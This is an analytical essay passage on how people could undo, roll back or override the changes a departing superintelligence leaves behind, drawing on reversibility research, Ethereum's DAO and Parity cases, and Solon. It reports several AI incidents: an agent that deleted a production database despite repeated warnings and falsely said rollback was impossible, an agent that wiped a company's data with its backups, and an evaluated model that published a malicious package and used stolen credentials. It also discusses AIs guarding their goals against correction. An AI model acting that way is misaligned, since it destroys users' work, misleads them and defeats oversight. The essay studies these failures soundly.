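Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, taught agents to guess which of two observations came first. An intact vase always comes before a broken one, and events that always occur in the same order probably have an irreversible change between them. For an agent that follows a policy *π*, let *φ* be the chance that it ever returns to its earlier state after an action. The method estimates a related quantity, *φ̄*, which is roughly how often the earlier state appears after the new one when both occur in the same run. Grinsztajn and colleagues proved that

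*φ̄* ≥ *φ*/2.

If *φ̄* is only 0.01, the agent's chance of getting back is at most 0.02. An agent can use such estimates to penalise irreversible actions or reject them. In simple tests, the agents learned never to fail and caused no side effects, even without seeing the reward. But an agent that always happens to visit one place before another may wrongly conclude that it can't go back. The method also needs experience to learn from, and nobody has ever ended ageing and then brought it back.

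More recent work emphasizes undoing mistakes more than predicting them. *Learning to Undo* (2025) combines estimates of reversibility with a rollback operation that returns the system to an earlier state. In two test environments, this combination cut catastrophic failures by more than 99% and earned roughly 55% to 66% more reward than a standard learning method. Most of the improvement came from rollback, and guessing the order of events without rollback made performance worse. Researchers can build a rollback operation into a simulation, but the paper leaves real-world equivalents to future work.

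The same ideas appear in research on AI agents that use software tools. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the information in an agent's context, which engineers can always roll back, from the agent's effects on the world, which they can reverse only in part. Deleting an AI discards the context and leaves the effects, which is almost the opposite of what people would need. *POLAR* (2026) works out a sequence of recovery steps before an agent acts, so that a person can inspect them before approving the action. A departing AI could give people a similar list for each change, and they could practise the steps while it was still there to help.

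*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 software tools into five classes by how well their effects can be reversed. Of the 203 tools not rated harmless, 115 are in the class that is hardest to undo. These labels are drafts. Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and the results matched only 75. In 67 cases the review placed the tool in a higher class, partly because of different assumptions about who would do the recovering. Even for ordinary software, it can be hard to say whether an action is reversible.

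### Who has to be able to undo it

The gridworld measures are based on what the agent itself could still reach. This made sense for Turner and colleagues, who imagined designers noticing a mistake, correcting the reward and setting the same agent to work again, but nobody can do that once the AI has withdrawn.

Suppose the AI in the corridor can pull crates as well as push them, but people can only push. The AI can get from any of the six arrangements to any other, so relative reachability gives it no penalty for either push. It puts the crate against the wall to earn the extra 0.1 and then leaves. The people who take its place can no longer reach half of the arrangements.

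The measure would therefore have to use people's abilities in place of the AI's. If *P*(*x*; *y*) is the chance that people could get from *x* to *y* without the AI, and *e* is the state of the world at the AI's exit, the penalty becomes

(1/|*S*|) Σ max(*P*(*s*′; *s*) − *P*(*e*; *s*), 0),

where *s* again runs over all possible states and *s*′ is the baseline. In the corridor, this restores the penalties of 1/6 and 1/2.

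Such a measure would give the AI a reason to leave people a way to undo its changes. Stephen's AI would have received a large penalty for stranding him on Mars, but a much smaller one if it had left him a ship and taught him to fly it. The penalty would also depend on how long the repair takes. If each year of delay multiplies reachability by 0.95, a 30-year journey home scores only 0.21, even if it is certain to succeed.

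Estimating *P* is the hard part. The AI would have to forecast whether people would notice a problem, agree about it, and have the means and time to fix it. It should also predict what people will probably do, because a repair helps only if someone thinks of it. An AI with a mistaken belief about people could easily get this wrong, and none of the gridworld experiments tested it.

### Stored copies of the earlier state

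The AI could also keep a record of how things were. Waghmare and Sufi list three requirements for restoring something exactly. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person responsible must already be able to restore that state without help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed version. A perfect archive that only the AI could read would meet just the first requirement.

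Restoring even a usable copy can do damage. In 48 small tests with text files, Waghmare and Sufi compared ways of undoing an agent's edit, including cases where someone else had since changed the file. Restoring the old copy also erased that person's work. A merge undid the agent's edit and kept the person's work when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping changes for a person to resolve. Similarly, people might be able to bring back a lost species without disturbing much else, but returning a whole continent to how it was fifty years earlier would destroy everything its inhabitants had built since.

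People also have to know that the copy exists. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI agent when it deleted his live database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles, and Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to make changes. The agent then said it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. The AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) quotes Lemkin's post of 19 July: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

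Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, but also reports that the agent was wrong to say a rollback would not work. The Stack found that Replit's introductory guide already said a rollback would include database changes. SaaStr attributes the error to the agent's lack of access to Replit's internal documentation. Lemkin told Fortune that he now knew to challenge such claims. If a superintelligence told people before removing itself that a change was permanent, they would have much more trouble checking.

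The opposite mistake is to keep the copy where the same error can destroy it. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the same command deleted the backups stored on the same volume as the database. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. The hosting company, Railway, at first indicated that it couldn't recover the data. According to Tom's Hardware, it later recovered the data, apparently in full, and applied its 48-hour delay on deletions more widely.

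Both firms got their data back because a separate company still had a copy and knew how to use it. An AI that withdrew would have to leave people something equivalent that its own mistakes could not damage. These cases are little evidence of whether a superintelligence would do that, but they show how easily an agent or a hosting company can misjudge what is recoverable.

### Changes in one region

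If the AI changed only one region at first, everyone else could compare the results with their own lives and help with repairs. Suppose that 1% of people live in the region and a mistake would stay there 80% of the time, but otherwise spread to everyone. The expected share of people affected is

0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.208, or about 21%.

Spreading accounts for about 96% of that figure, so the trial's value depends almost entirely on keeping the change inside the region. Some changes, such as a new gas in the atmosphere, would spread almost by definition.

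Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a small failure of this kind. The company had asked its Claude models to break into fictional computer systems and told them they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner. In one test, the model Mythos 5 found instructions telling a made-up company's staff to install a software package that didn't exist. It created a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, a public registry used by programmers worldwide.

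The model first wrote in its reasoning that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, but it then concluded that it was in a simulation. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The package copied the company's credentials, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems.

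PyPI's automatic defences removed the package, but by then the 15 systems had run it, and removing it couldn't undo the theft of the credentials. The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI had disclosed a break-in by its own models. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

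Only six of those runs led to a break-in, and the models were looking for ways into other systems because this was a test of hacking. An AI trying out a new climate or a new set of laws might have no reason to look for a way out of its region. But Anthropic and its partner wrongly believed the test was closed, and people could make the same mistake about a region.

### Changes that lapse unless people renew them

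The AI could give its changes an expiry date. The guards on Mars, for example, might shut down after ten years unless people renewed them. People could then get rid of a bad change by doing nothing, without needing special technology. The mechanism would have to work without the AI, and it would not serve its purpose if a caretaker could renew everything on people's behalf.

An expiry date is riskier for changes that people come to depend on. If each ten-year renewal has a 2% chance of failing by accident, perhaps because of a war or a lost key, the chance that a good change survives 20 renewals is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If the change keeps people from ageing, there is a 33% chance of a lapse that could kill billions. A warning period would help, as would a gradual lapse that people could still stop.

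If the AI's changes expire unless people renew them, expiry can end only the changes that depend on continued action. It could switch off the guards, but it wouldn't bring Stephen home or give him back his old life. People might also keep renewing a harmful change because the AI had altered them to like it, or because those who benefited from it controlled the renewals.

### What nobody can restore

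If a couple spend thirty years on different planets, a ship can reunite them, but they will still have lost those years. If people die because of a flaw in the design, a later repair can save only those who come after them. A complete record of someone's brain might allow a future civilisation to build a person with the same memories, but people disagree about whether that would be the same person, and any memories formed after the recording would be missing.

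Waghmare and Sufi point out that people can't take back information either. If the AI had taught everybody how to make a terrible weapon, restoring every laboratory to its earlier state wouldn't make anyone forget.

Caution also allows irreversible harm. While the AI runs its trials, people keep dying of old age. A penalty that compares each action with doing nothing doesn't count these deaths, because they would also happen if the AI did nothing.

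Suppose a change is worth 1 unit a year, but has a 10% chance of containing a permanent flaw that halves its value. A ten-year trial would reduce that chance to 2%. If the design lasts *T* years, counting from now, acting at once is worth 0.95*T* on average, while waiting is worth 0.99(*T* − 10). Waiting is better only if *T* is more than about 248 years. By this calculation, the trial is easily worthwhile for a design meant to last thousands of years, but people who die during the trial will not benefit from the change.

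## Powers of override left to people

Even a cautious AI will probably leave some mistakes behind, so people will need some power to suspend, amend or reverse parts of its design after it has gone. This override could be a rollback order, or an amendment rule that lets people change the rules the AI left in force. If the AI is dormant, they might recall it. A removal switch isn't strictly an override, because it leaves the design as it is, but people could easily mistake it for one.

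| | Who triggers it | What carries it out | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal switch | Voters, or whoever holds the switch | The AI, or equipment that cuts its power | Only what the AI would have done next |
| Rollback order | Voters, a court or the people harmed | People, prepared machinery or a caretaker | The state of the world, or part of it |
| Amendment rule | Voters or a legislature | The machinery that applies the rules | How the rules work from then on |
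| Recall | Whoever can send the wake-up signal | The AI | Potentially anything, depending on the AI's values |

The later people press a removal switch, the more harmful changes may remain after the AI is gone. Suppose an AI makes one harmful change at the start of each year, and each change takes 1 unit of value from people in that year and every later one. People switch the AI off at the end of the tenth year, when they have lost 55 units. The ten changes remain, so people lose another 10 units a year, or 900 over the next 90 years. If they had left the AI running, they would have lost 4,995 units in the same period. Pressing the switch therefore prevents 4,095 units of loss, but nearly all the harm people do suffer comes after they press it.

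A rollback order could reverse those ten changes if something can carry it out and a record of the earlier state survives. Even then, it may be too crude to be useful. Suppose Stephen's neighbours value their young bodies at 80 units and the loss of their families at −30. A complete rollback would leave them 50 units worse off, so they would be unwise to order one, even though the flaw is real and most of them hate it. An order that can only restore everything protects people against a design that is bad overall, but to correct a near-miss error they need to be able to restore one part and keep the rest.

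An amendment rule is more precise, but it covers only what the AI left in the form of rules. People could use it to repeal a ban on space travel, but not to bring anyone home. It also fails if the procedure is too demanding. Yudkowsky would like people to have to compromise when they write rules, but not when they change the rules for writing rules. Most written constitutions do roughly the opposite by making their amendment procedure especially hard to change. His arrangement would save people from being stuck with a bad procedure, but it might also let a temporary majority rewrite the procedure to keep itself in power.

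A recall could repair far more than an amendment, but the recalled AI has the same values it had when it withdrew. In the earlier example with health, comfort and liberty, suppose the exit rule made the AI withdraw at (12.5, 12.5, 5), and people recall it to complain that they have too little liberty. Its proxy leaves liberty out, so it raises its score from 5.05 to 5.42 by taking nearly all the liberty they still have. True value then falls from 6.66 to 0.81.

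The recall would work much better if the AI's mistake was a false belief about people, which it would want to correct, than if its goal was wrong. Suppose a recall gains people 50 units in the first case and loses them 100 in the second. They should then wake the AI only if they are more than two-thirds sure that the mistake was a false belief. But both kinds of mistake could lead to the same complaint.

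People wouldn't need to gamble if they could correct the AI's goal. Yudkowsky expected an AI with a fixed goal to protect that goal from tampering, so he looked for a kind of goal that people could correct and that would stay correctable as the AI rewrote itself. The makers would have to build in such a goal before the AI withdrew. People might get another chance while the AI was dormant, because it couldn't resist an edit then, but they would have to understand a superintelligence's program well enough to edit it. The AI might also have taken precautions against editing before it became dormant.

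### CEV's escape hatch

In the story, the AI's maker added the 90% clause to a goal that was already wrong. The clause has one trigger and one response, and it does nothing about a disaster that leads only 80% of people to ask for the AI's death. By contrast, Yudkowsky writes that the escape hatch in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is not "an awkward added clause", because it follows from the AI's basic task of doing what people would want. If people's extrapolated wishes are against a rule, the AI has no reason to keep it.

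CEV should also respond sooner than a clause that counts complaints. The AI is supposed to search for errors, unforeseen consequences and anything that later generations would find revolting. If it predicts that people will object to a rule, it changes the rule now. If a rule did harm that nobody noticed for 30 years, the clause would leave it in place for at least that long, while CEV might change it before it hurt anybody.

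In Yudkowsky's first version, the AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. In his example, people in the distant future will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons that nobody alive today could understand. That may not be a good reason for the AI to fill everyone's life with cheesecake now, but it probably is a good reason to stop people from destroying all the cheesecakes. The strength and clarity of preferences matter too, so a strong, settled preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky later worried that these rules would make large changes too dependent on compromise.

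People can't easily check whether this escape hatch works. Yudkowsky guesses that CEV would harm humanity if it argued with people or even showed them its reasoning, since people ought to develop their own philosophies. If half the world objected to a rule and the AI left it in force, the AI might have worked out that they would change their minds if they knew more, or it might have misjudged them. It wouldn't explain itself in either case, so they would have trouble telling which had happened. Yudkowsky accepts that the extrapolation might be wrong, and he says that CEV would have no moral authority and that he would not be obliged to agree with it. But his disagreement would change the rules only if the AI took it into account.

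The hatch therefore depends on a process that keeps running. When people object to a rule, the AI has to notice, estimate whether they would still object if they knew more, choose a better rule and put it into force. An AI that has removed itself can't do any of this. Before leaving, it could try to forecast every objection and build in a response to each. If it has a 95% chance of foreseeing all the serious objections that arise in any given decade, the chance that it misses none over 500 years is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

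Some objections may be impossible to foresee because they depend on decisions that people haven't made yet. Yudkowsky wants CEV to leave the options open in such cases and wait for people to decide. A departing AI can also leave options open, but it won't be there to act on the decision. If it hands over to direct voting, the rules can still change when people object, but they will no longer change before people object, and people will have to manage the changes themselves.

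### Caretakers and the AI Nanny

A departing AI could instead leave a caretaker running to respond to objections. Goertzel's AI nanny is an example of what such a caretaker might be like, although people would build it themselves, before the superintelligence. He imagines it about as far above people as people are above apes. It would help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of common goods, and it would block any technology that threatened its work. Goertzel would also give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence.

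The nanny would have a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. This protects people only as far as the nanny can predict their opposition, and it doesn't protect a minority. It also applies only to what the nanny is about to do, so it gives people no way to reverse something the nanny has already done.

The nanny would also have to keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggested that it was misinterpreting its goals. They could argue for a different interpretation, but the nanny would decide whether they were right, and the goals would stay fixed. Goertzel admits that it might misinterpret this instruction too, and he recommends getting a feel for how the system behaves before giving it too much power. He replies only "Oops" to the possibility that somebody would notice a fatal flaw shortly after the launch,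 when it was too late to undo the mistake.

Another worry is that the developers might secretly build in an override that only they could use. Goertzel replies that they would have good reason not to, because anyone who suspected it might capture and torture them for the password. He adds that an open, international and democratic project would reduce the risk. The torture argument is equally a problem for an official override. Anyone who alone held the password to a powerful caretaker would be a target for kidnapping, so many people would have to share control of the override.

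The planned handover after at most 200 years is an exit rule with a deadline, which people can easily check but which doesn't depend on how things are going. If people learned how to build a trustworthy superintelligence after 20 years, they might have to wait another 180, though Goertzel thinks they would be having a pretty good time. If they still hadn't learned after 200 years, they might launch the nanny again for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a better condition for handing over. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* also considers a permanent nanny, which would give people no such chance to reconsider.

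Every handover or relaunch lets people correct the goals, but they could also get them wrong. If each one has a 95% chance of going well, the chance that five in a row go well is about 77%. After the last handover, people again have a superintelligence that must either stay or leave.

*Nanny AI*, a short encyclopedia entry on the proposal, reports an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who suggested that programming a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a fully friendly AI. Goertzel answers a similar complaint by saying that the really hard problem is keeping an AI's goals intact while it radically improves itself, and the nanny wouldn't radically improve itself. That seems a fair answer about stability, but the nanny must also start with the right goals, and a near-miss error could occur just as easily in setting them.

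A caretaker with a smaller job might avoid most of the difficulty. If it only has to maintain some spaceships and unlock them on request, it doesn't need much of a theory of human value.

### What carries out a rollback

A small caretaker can't undo very much. Some reversals are easier than the original change, and people might be able to switch off guards that they could never have built. Others may be just as hard. If it took a superintelligence to alter everybody's mind without killing them, it would probably take something comparable to change them back.

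Suppose the people on Mars want a way to reverse what the AI did to them. The AI could leave a fleet of ships with automatic pilots, which would need very little intelligence to carry out one order well. But the fleet would solve only the problem of distance. The AI could instead leave a machine that did whatever a majority asked, which could also deal with problems nobody had foreseen. People would then have something close to a superintelligence at their service, and it would be hard to say that the AI had really withdrawn rather than, at most, paused.

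A machine that people could ask for anything would bring back the problem that the AI's withdrawal was meant to solve, because they might stop trying to do things for themselves, much as they might have with the original AI. The machine would also have to interpret their orders. "Give us back our liberty" could mean many things, and a machine that understood liberty slightly wrongly would introduce the same kind of near-miss error into the repair. An order such as "launch ship 12" carries hardly any risk of this, but it works only if someone has already built the ship.

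The AI could therefore prepare machinery for the most likely repairs before it left, test each repair while it could still help, and leave a more capable caretaker for a limited time in case of surprises. For example, if half of the remaining flaws came to light every 20 years, a caretaker that shut down after 60 years would still be running when people discovered seven-eighths of them. People would have to handle the rest without it, and these might include some of the worst, since a flaw that takes centuries to appear may have spread everywhere by then.

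The makers could also limit the caretaker to restoring recorded earlier states, so that nobody could order it to build a new kind of prison. But whoever gave the orders could still use it as a weapon by threatening to bring back ageing.

### How many people have to object

Somebody has to decide how many people it takes to trigger an override. Suppose the design badly harms 15% of people and suits everyone else, and people can undo it only if 90% ask. If only those it harms object, the design stays in place. To reach 90%, they would have to persuade about 88% of the people it suits.

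An AI that alters minds can also make a high threshold unreachable. If it has altered half the voters so that they approve of the design, requests can't exceed 50%, even if everybody else objects. To defeat a 90% rule, it would need to alter only 11% of them. In general, if a share *a* of the voters will approve whatever happens, and a share *b* of the rest object, the requests come to

(1 − *a*)*b*.

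With *a* at 0.3 and *b* at 0.8, 56% of voters support a change. That is enough under a simple majority rule but not under a two-thirds rule, even though four-fifths of the people whose minds the AI left alone want a change. Leaving the altered voters out of the count would solve this, but someone would have to identify them, and they would lose their vote because of something the AI did to them.

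A lower threshold creates different dangers. If any 10% could undo part of the design, the harmed 15% could protect themselves, but any other 10% could bring back ageing, or threaten to do so unless the rest met their demands. If there were ten equal factions, each with an independent 5% chance of wanting to undo a beneficial change, the change would have only about a 60% chance of surviving.

Arbital describes an extreme version of this problem, which it credits to Thomas Cederborg. People bargain over the future, and if they can't agree, a lottery makes one of them dictator. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as the others' heaven is good. For the other 99%, a failure to agree is worth

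0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01.

The other 99% would do better to give the 1% all the world's resources in return for a promise not to create the hell, and be left with 0. So 1% of the population could take the entire future. The lottery gives them this power. If the design stayed in force when people couldn't agree, the 1% would have nothing to threaten anyone with, although people who benefited from a flaw would have no reason to bargain.

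Majorities can misuse an override too. Yudkowsky admits that under CEV, a united 80% of humanity might vote to exclude the other 20%. Arbital describes a case in which 90% of people, even after extrapolation, would want it to be legal to create artificial people and hurt them. It suggests giving the extrapolated wishes of those who helped to build the AI a yes-or-no vote on the result. If they rejected it, the AI would try again, leaving out any parts of people's wishes that would disregard others if they had the power. After a second rejection, it would shut down.

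A similar check might work for an override if a second body could reject a change but not write one. The choice of that body would be controversial, and everyone else might wonder why the AI's makers deserved the job. Arbital's procedure also runs inside the AI, so people would need a substitute for it after the AI withdrew.

Another approach is to weight votes by how much people care. Arbital mentions a model by Nick Bostrom in which the supporters of each view have a limited amount of influence and can spend much of it on the decision that matters most to them. Voters could similarly each get 100 points to spread over every part of the design. Suppose each of the harmed 15% spends all 100 points against the rule that harms them, and everyone else spends 10 points defending it. For every hundred voters, there would be 1,500 points against the rule and 850 for it, so the rule would be removed.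 This would be much fairer to a minority in serious trouble, but it would also help a fanatical faction, whose members might care just as much.

The threshold could also vary with what people want to do. For example, 10% of voters might be able to suspend a rule for a year while people looked into the complaint, but it might take a majority to abolish it. This fits Yudkowsky's view that it should be easier to stop something than to start it. A low threshold for suspension works only if the suspension is fairly harmless. A year without the machinery that prevents ageing might be bearable, but a year without the guards on Mars could get a lot of people killed.

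### What an undo option is worth

Economists have studied a similar question about whether to develop wild land now or leave it alone until more is known. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974) introduced the idea that keeping such a choice open can have value. The OECD calls this quasi-option value and explains that it requires uncertainty, an irreversible choice and an opportunity to learn more.

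Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give a simple version with two periods. A planner who develops the land in the first period can't restore it in the second. Let *D* be the later value of developed land and *P* the later value of wild land, both of which are uncertain at first. If the planner waits but learns nothing, she has to choose by the averages and expects the larger of E[*D*] and E[*P*]. If she learns the true values before choosing, she can pick whichever is better each time. The option value is the difference:

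OV = E[max(*D*, *P*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*P*]).

The value that later information adds to keeping a choice open can't be negative, because a planner can always ignore the information. Its formula is much like the one for the robot's gain from waiting in the off-switch game, where the robot also keeps a choice open for somebody who will know more.

A partly hypothetical example involves a wild perennial relative of corn in a remote part of Mexico. Breeders might use it to make corn cheaper to grow, but only if the land stays wild. On the assumed figures, the expected future benefit is about $3.1 billion from developing the land and $0.76 billion from preserving it. Preservation has only a 25% chance of bringing any benefit, but that benefit could be as much as $6.8 billion. Keeping the option open is therefore worth $0.328 billion, and the planner should develop the land at once only if the immediate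 benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

People can value the power to undo an AI's design in a similar way. Suppose the design is worth 100 with probability 0.8 and −100 otherwise. If nobody can undo it, its expected value is

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60.

Now suppose that people can undo a bad design, which leaves them at −10 because of the harm and trouble in the meantime. If they always recognise a bad design, the expected value is

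0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 10 = 78.

The power to undo the design is then worth 18 units. But if people detect only half of the bad designs, the expected value falls to 69. If they also mistakenly undo 10% of the good designs, with the same result of −10, it falls to 60.2, which is hardly better than having no power to undo the design.

False alarms do so much damage here because good designs are four times as common as bad ones, and because people lose 110 units when they undo a good design but save only 90 when they undo a bad one. If *d* is the share of bad designs that they undo and *f* is the share of good ones, the power is worth

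18*d* − 88*f*.

Unlike the planner's option value, the value of this power can be negative, because people may act on a mistaken judgement. The power would be worth more if they trusted the AI less. With even odds of a good or a bad design, it would be worth 45*d* − 55*f*, where *d* is the share of bad designs they detect and *f* is the share of good designs they undo. Detecting half the bad designs and undoing a tenth of the good ones would therefore gain them 17 units.

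A lower threshold lets people undo more of the bad designs, but also more of the good ones. The detection rates in this table are invented.

| Share of people who must ask | Bad designs undone | Good designs undone | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 0% | 60.9 |
| 60% | 50% | 2% | 67.2 |
| 30% | 80% | 10% | 65.6 |
| 10% | 95% | 40% | 41.9 |

With these figures, 60% is the best of the four thresholds, and 10% is much worse than having no override. At 90%, the override does no harm but almost no good.

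An override that people can use repeatedly has more chances to go wrong. Suppose each generation has a 50% chance of undoing a bad design and a 10% chance of undoing a good one. After ten generations, people will almost certainly have undone a bad design, but they will also have undone a good one about 65% of the time. If we ignore the timing of these changes, the expected value is only about 21. People could avoid most of this loss if they could restore a design they had undone by mistake. If restoring it left them with 80 units rather than −10, a single use of the override with the original error rates would have an expected value of 67.4 instead of 60.2.

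These calculations concern a design already in force, whereas Arrow and Fisher's planner keeps her options open by waiting. Her case for waiting depends on what Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call "independent learning", which means that information about the land arrives at the same rate whether or not anyone develops it. *Option Value* defends this assumption by arguing that people learn what a wild species is worth by researching it, not by developing its habitat. But people will probably learn most about an AI's design by living under it. If they learn nothing while they wait, waiting has no option value, but the power to undo the design is still worth up to 18 units.

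Fisher and Hanemann also point out that option value differs from the value of information. If the planner is going to develop the land at once in any case, finding out later what the wild plants were worth doesn't help her. Similarly, a departing AI's full and honest account of everything that could be wrong with its design would be useless to people who couldn't change anything.

An override is worth having only if its value exceeds the risk from whatever carries it out. Suppose people can undo the design only with the help of a caretaker, which has a chance *k* of going wrong and leaving them with an outcome worth −100, however good the design was. If people never misjudge a design, they should accept the caretaker as long as *k* is below about 10%. If they detect only half of the bad designs but never undo a good one, the limit is about 5%. If they also undo a tenth of the good designs,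 the limit is about 0.1%, and they would probably be better off without the caretaker.

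## Rules and systems whose makers could not be called back

People have often lived under rules whose makers had died, left or given up the power to change them, and some of those rules needed repair. These cases are analogies, because no superintelligence has ever withdrawn from a world it had changed.

### Two losses on Ethereum

Ethereum is a network of computers that all keep the same ledger of who owns a digital currency called ether. The ledger also holds programs called smart contracts, which store ether and pay it out according to their code. Once a contract is on the ledger, its author normally can't edit it.

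One of these contracts, the DAO, pooled its members' ether for investment. It paid people before it reduced their balances, so a program could collect the same ether repeatedly by starting a new withdrawal before the last one finished. Somebody started draining the DAO this way in June 2016. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin told users in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016) that the attacker couldn't withdraw the ether for about 27 days, even if nobody intervened.

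The ether was still in known accounts, so users could take it back by changing the ledger. This required a hard fork, a change to the network's software that older versions reject, so everyone who ran a computer on the network had to choose whether to install it. In *To fork or not to fork*, a post on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, Wilcke (2016) wrote that no choice was the right one and that neither the foundation nor any other single body could decide. An online vote set the default in the main software, and *Initial Crypto-asset Offerings (ICOs), tokenization and corporate governance* (2019) puts the share in favour at 87.28%.

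The fork took effect on 20 July, 33 days after Buterin's notice. It moved about 12 million ether, including some that friendly hackers had taken out of the DAO for safety, into a contract that let the DAO's members withdraw their share. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that roughly 85% of miners, who add new entries to the ledger, had adopted the fork.

According to the official record, *EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017), the fork moved the balances of a fixed list of accounts and left the network's rules alone. This was much narrower than the return to the time before the hack that *Collective intelligence and the blockchain* (2021) describes. Stephen's neighbours on Mars would need the same kind of partial repair.

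The second loss seems to have been an accident, and the person responsible gained nothing from it. Parity Technologies made wallets that required several owners to approve a payment, and hundreds of them relied on one shared program. Nobody had run the function that gave this program an owner. Proskauer, a law firm, notes that somebody pointed out the danger in August 2017 and recommended running the function. Sophos recounts that Parity took this as a suggested enhancement and left it for a later update. On 6 November, a user called devops199 ran the function, became the owner and made the program delete itself. He then reported this on GitHub in *anyone can kill your contract*. Parity counted 587 wallets that no longer worked, holding 513,774.16 ether, which Hacking Distributed (2017) valued at about $242 million a month later.

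Everyone could see what was wrong, and the missing code was still in the ledger's history. The cryptocurrency researcher Patrick McCorry told Fortune (2017) that only a hard fork could bring the program back. In 2018, *EIP-999* proposed restoring a patched version, but a vote went against it and the network never adopted it. Users had the means, since they had carried out a hard fork the year before the freeze, and *Reparo* (2020) later described a technical scheme that could have repaired both contracts. Agreement was the only one of the four requirements for a repair that they couldn't meet.

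### Why users reversed only one of them

The DAO's users had a deadline, after which the thief might have got away with the ether. The frozen ether would stay where it was, so delaying a decision about it seemed to do little harm.

The theft also threatened people who had never joined the DAO. The price of ether fell by more than 35%, and *Collective intelligence and the blockchain* points out that Ethereum was planning to give people power over the ledger in proportion to the ether they owned. Anyone who held 5% would have become extremely influential. The Parity freeze, by contrast, made roughly half a percent of all ether unusable without transferring it to anyone.

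Many users also distrusted the people asking for help. The Block's *Ethereum's coming-of-age moment* (2019) reports that 306,000 of the frozen ether, about 60%, belonged to Polkadot, a project that Parity was working on. In the discussion of *EIP-999*, critics asked why the network should rescue a firm from its own carelessness, and worried that so much money would give the firm a reason to bribe people. *EIP-XXXX*, a newer repair proposal that supporters wrote for the affected owners, says in reply that the vast majority of those owners were not Parity, which can be true even if most of the ether belonged to Polkadot.

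The DAO fork had also made another repair harder. *Security Analysis Methods on Ethereum Smart Contract Vulnerabilities* (2019) describes how some users rejected the fork and kept the old ledger going as Ethereum Classic, where the thief's ether is still valid. The developer Alex Van de Sande told Bitcoin Magazine that *EIP-999* would inevitably split the network again, and Brave New Coin reports that Parity said it had no intention of causing a split.

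Even people who wanted a repair disagreed about its form. An earlier Ethereum Improvement Proposal had suggested a standard procedure for recovering lost ether. A supporter of both proposals complained that people rejected the procedure on the grounds that recoveries should be rare exceptions, then rejected *EIP-999* because it helped only one group. Suppose 40% of users oppose any repair, 20% would accept only a general procedure, 20% would accept only a single rescue, and 20% would accept either. Each proposal then gets 40% and fails, although 60% of users want some repair. People trying to amend an AI's design could easily get stuck the same way.

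Caution was also sensible, because a careless repair might have caused new losses. Hacking Distributed warned that letting deleted programs come back could break a guarantee that other contracts relied on.

The owners may now lose their chance at a repair without anyone having decided against them. *EIP-XXXX* argues that a planned change in how Ethereum stores its data would complicate the repair and prepare the way for removing accounts unused for years, including the frozen wallets. It asks for a deliberate decision on the repair before that change. The people who wrote it have an obvious interest in urgency, but the worry is reasonable. If people put off a repair to an AI's design, they may build something on top of the flaw that makes the repair impossible.

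The comparison with a superintelligence is weakest on who runs the machinery. Parity's engineers were still available and knew how to fix their program. They lacked only the authority, which the people who ran the network could have given them. *Defining DLT Immutability* (2025) quotes an interview with one such operator, who said that "the community makes the decisions, and we ride along". Anyone who disagrees can leave or keep the old ledger. But the guards on Mars don't need anyone to install their software, and nobody can copy a planet so that each side gets the history it prefers.

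Many newer networks have an override from the start. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, cite a survey that found 16 of 166 networks could already freeze funds and another 19 could add the power with fairly small changes. They write that users paradoxically demand intervention during a crisis but at other times see the power to intervene as a back door. In May 2025, for example, holders of 90.9% of the voting power on a network called Sui supported the recovery of $162 million after a theft.

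Elem and Talmon also examined 705 incidents. Interventions aimed at single accounts or features contained losses at least as well as those that stopped a whole application or network, and were slightly faster at the median. This is modest evidence for repairing one part of a design rather than restoring everything, because networks with such precise controls may also have better engineers, and stopping a theft is much simpler than correcting a mistake that has shaped people's lives.

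### Solon and Lycurgus

Solon reformed the laws of Athens in about 594 BC and then left the city. Herodotus, writing some 150 years later, says he stayed away for ten years so that nobody could make him repeal any of the laws, though he claimed to be going to see the world. The Athenians, Herodotus says, had sworn to keep the laws for ten years and could not repeal them without him. Plutarch, writing much later still, adds that people had been coming to Solon every day to praise the laws, criticise them or ask what they meant, and that he hoped the Athenians would get used to them while he was gone.

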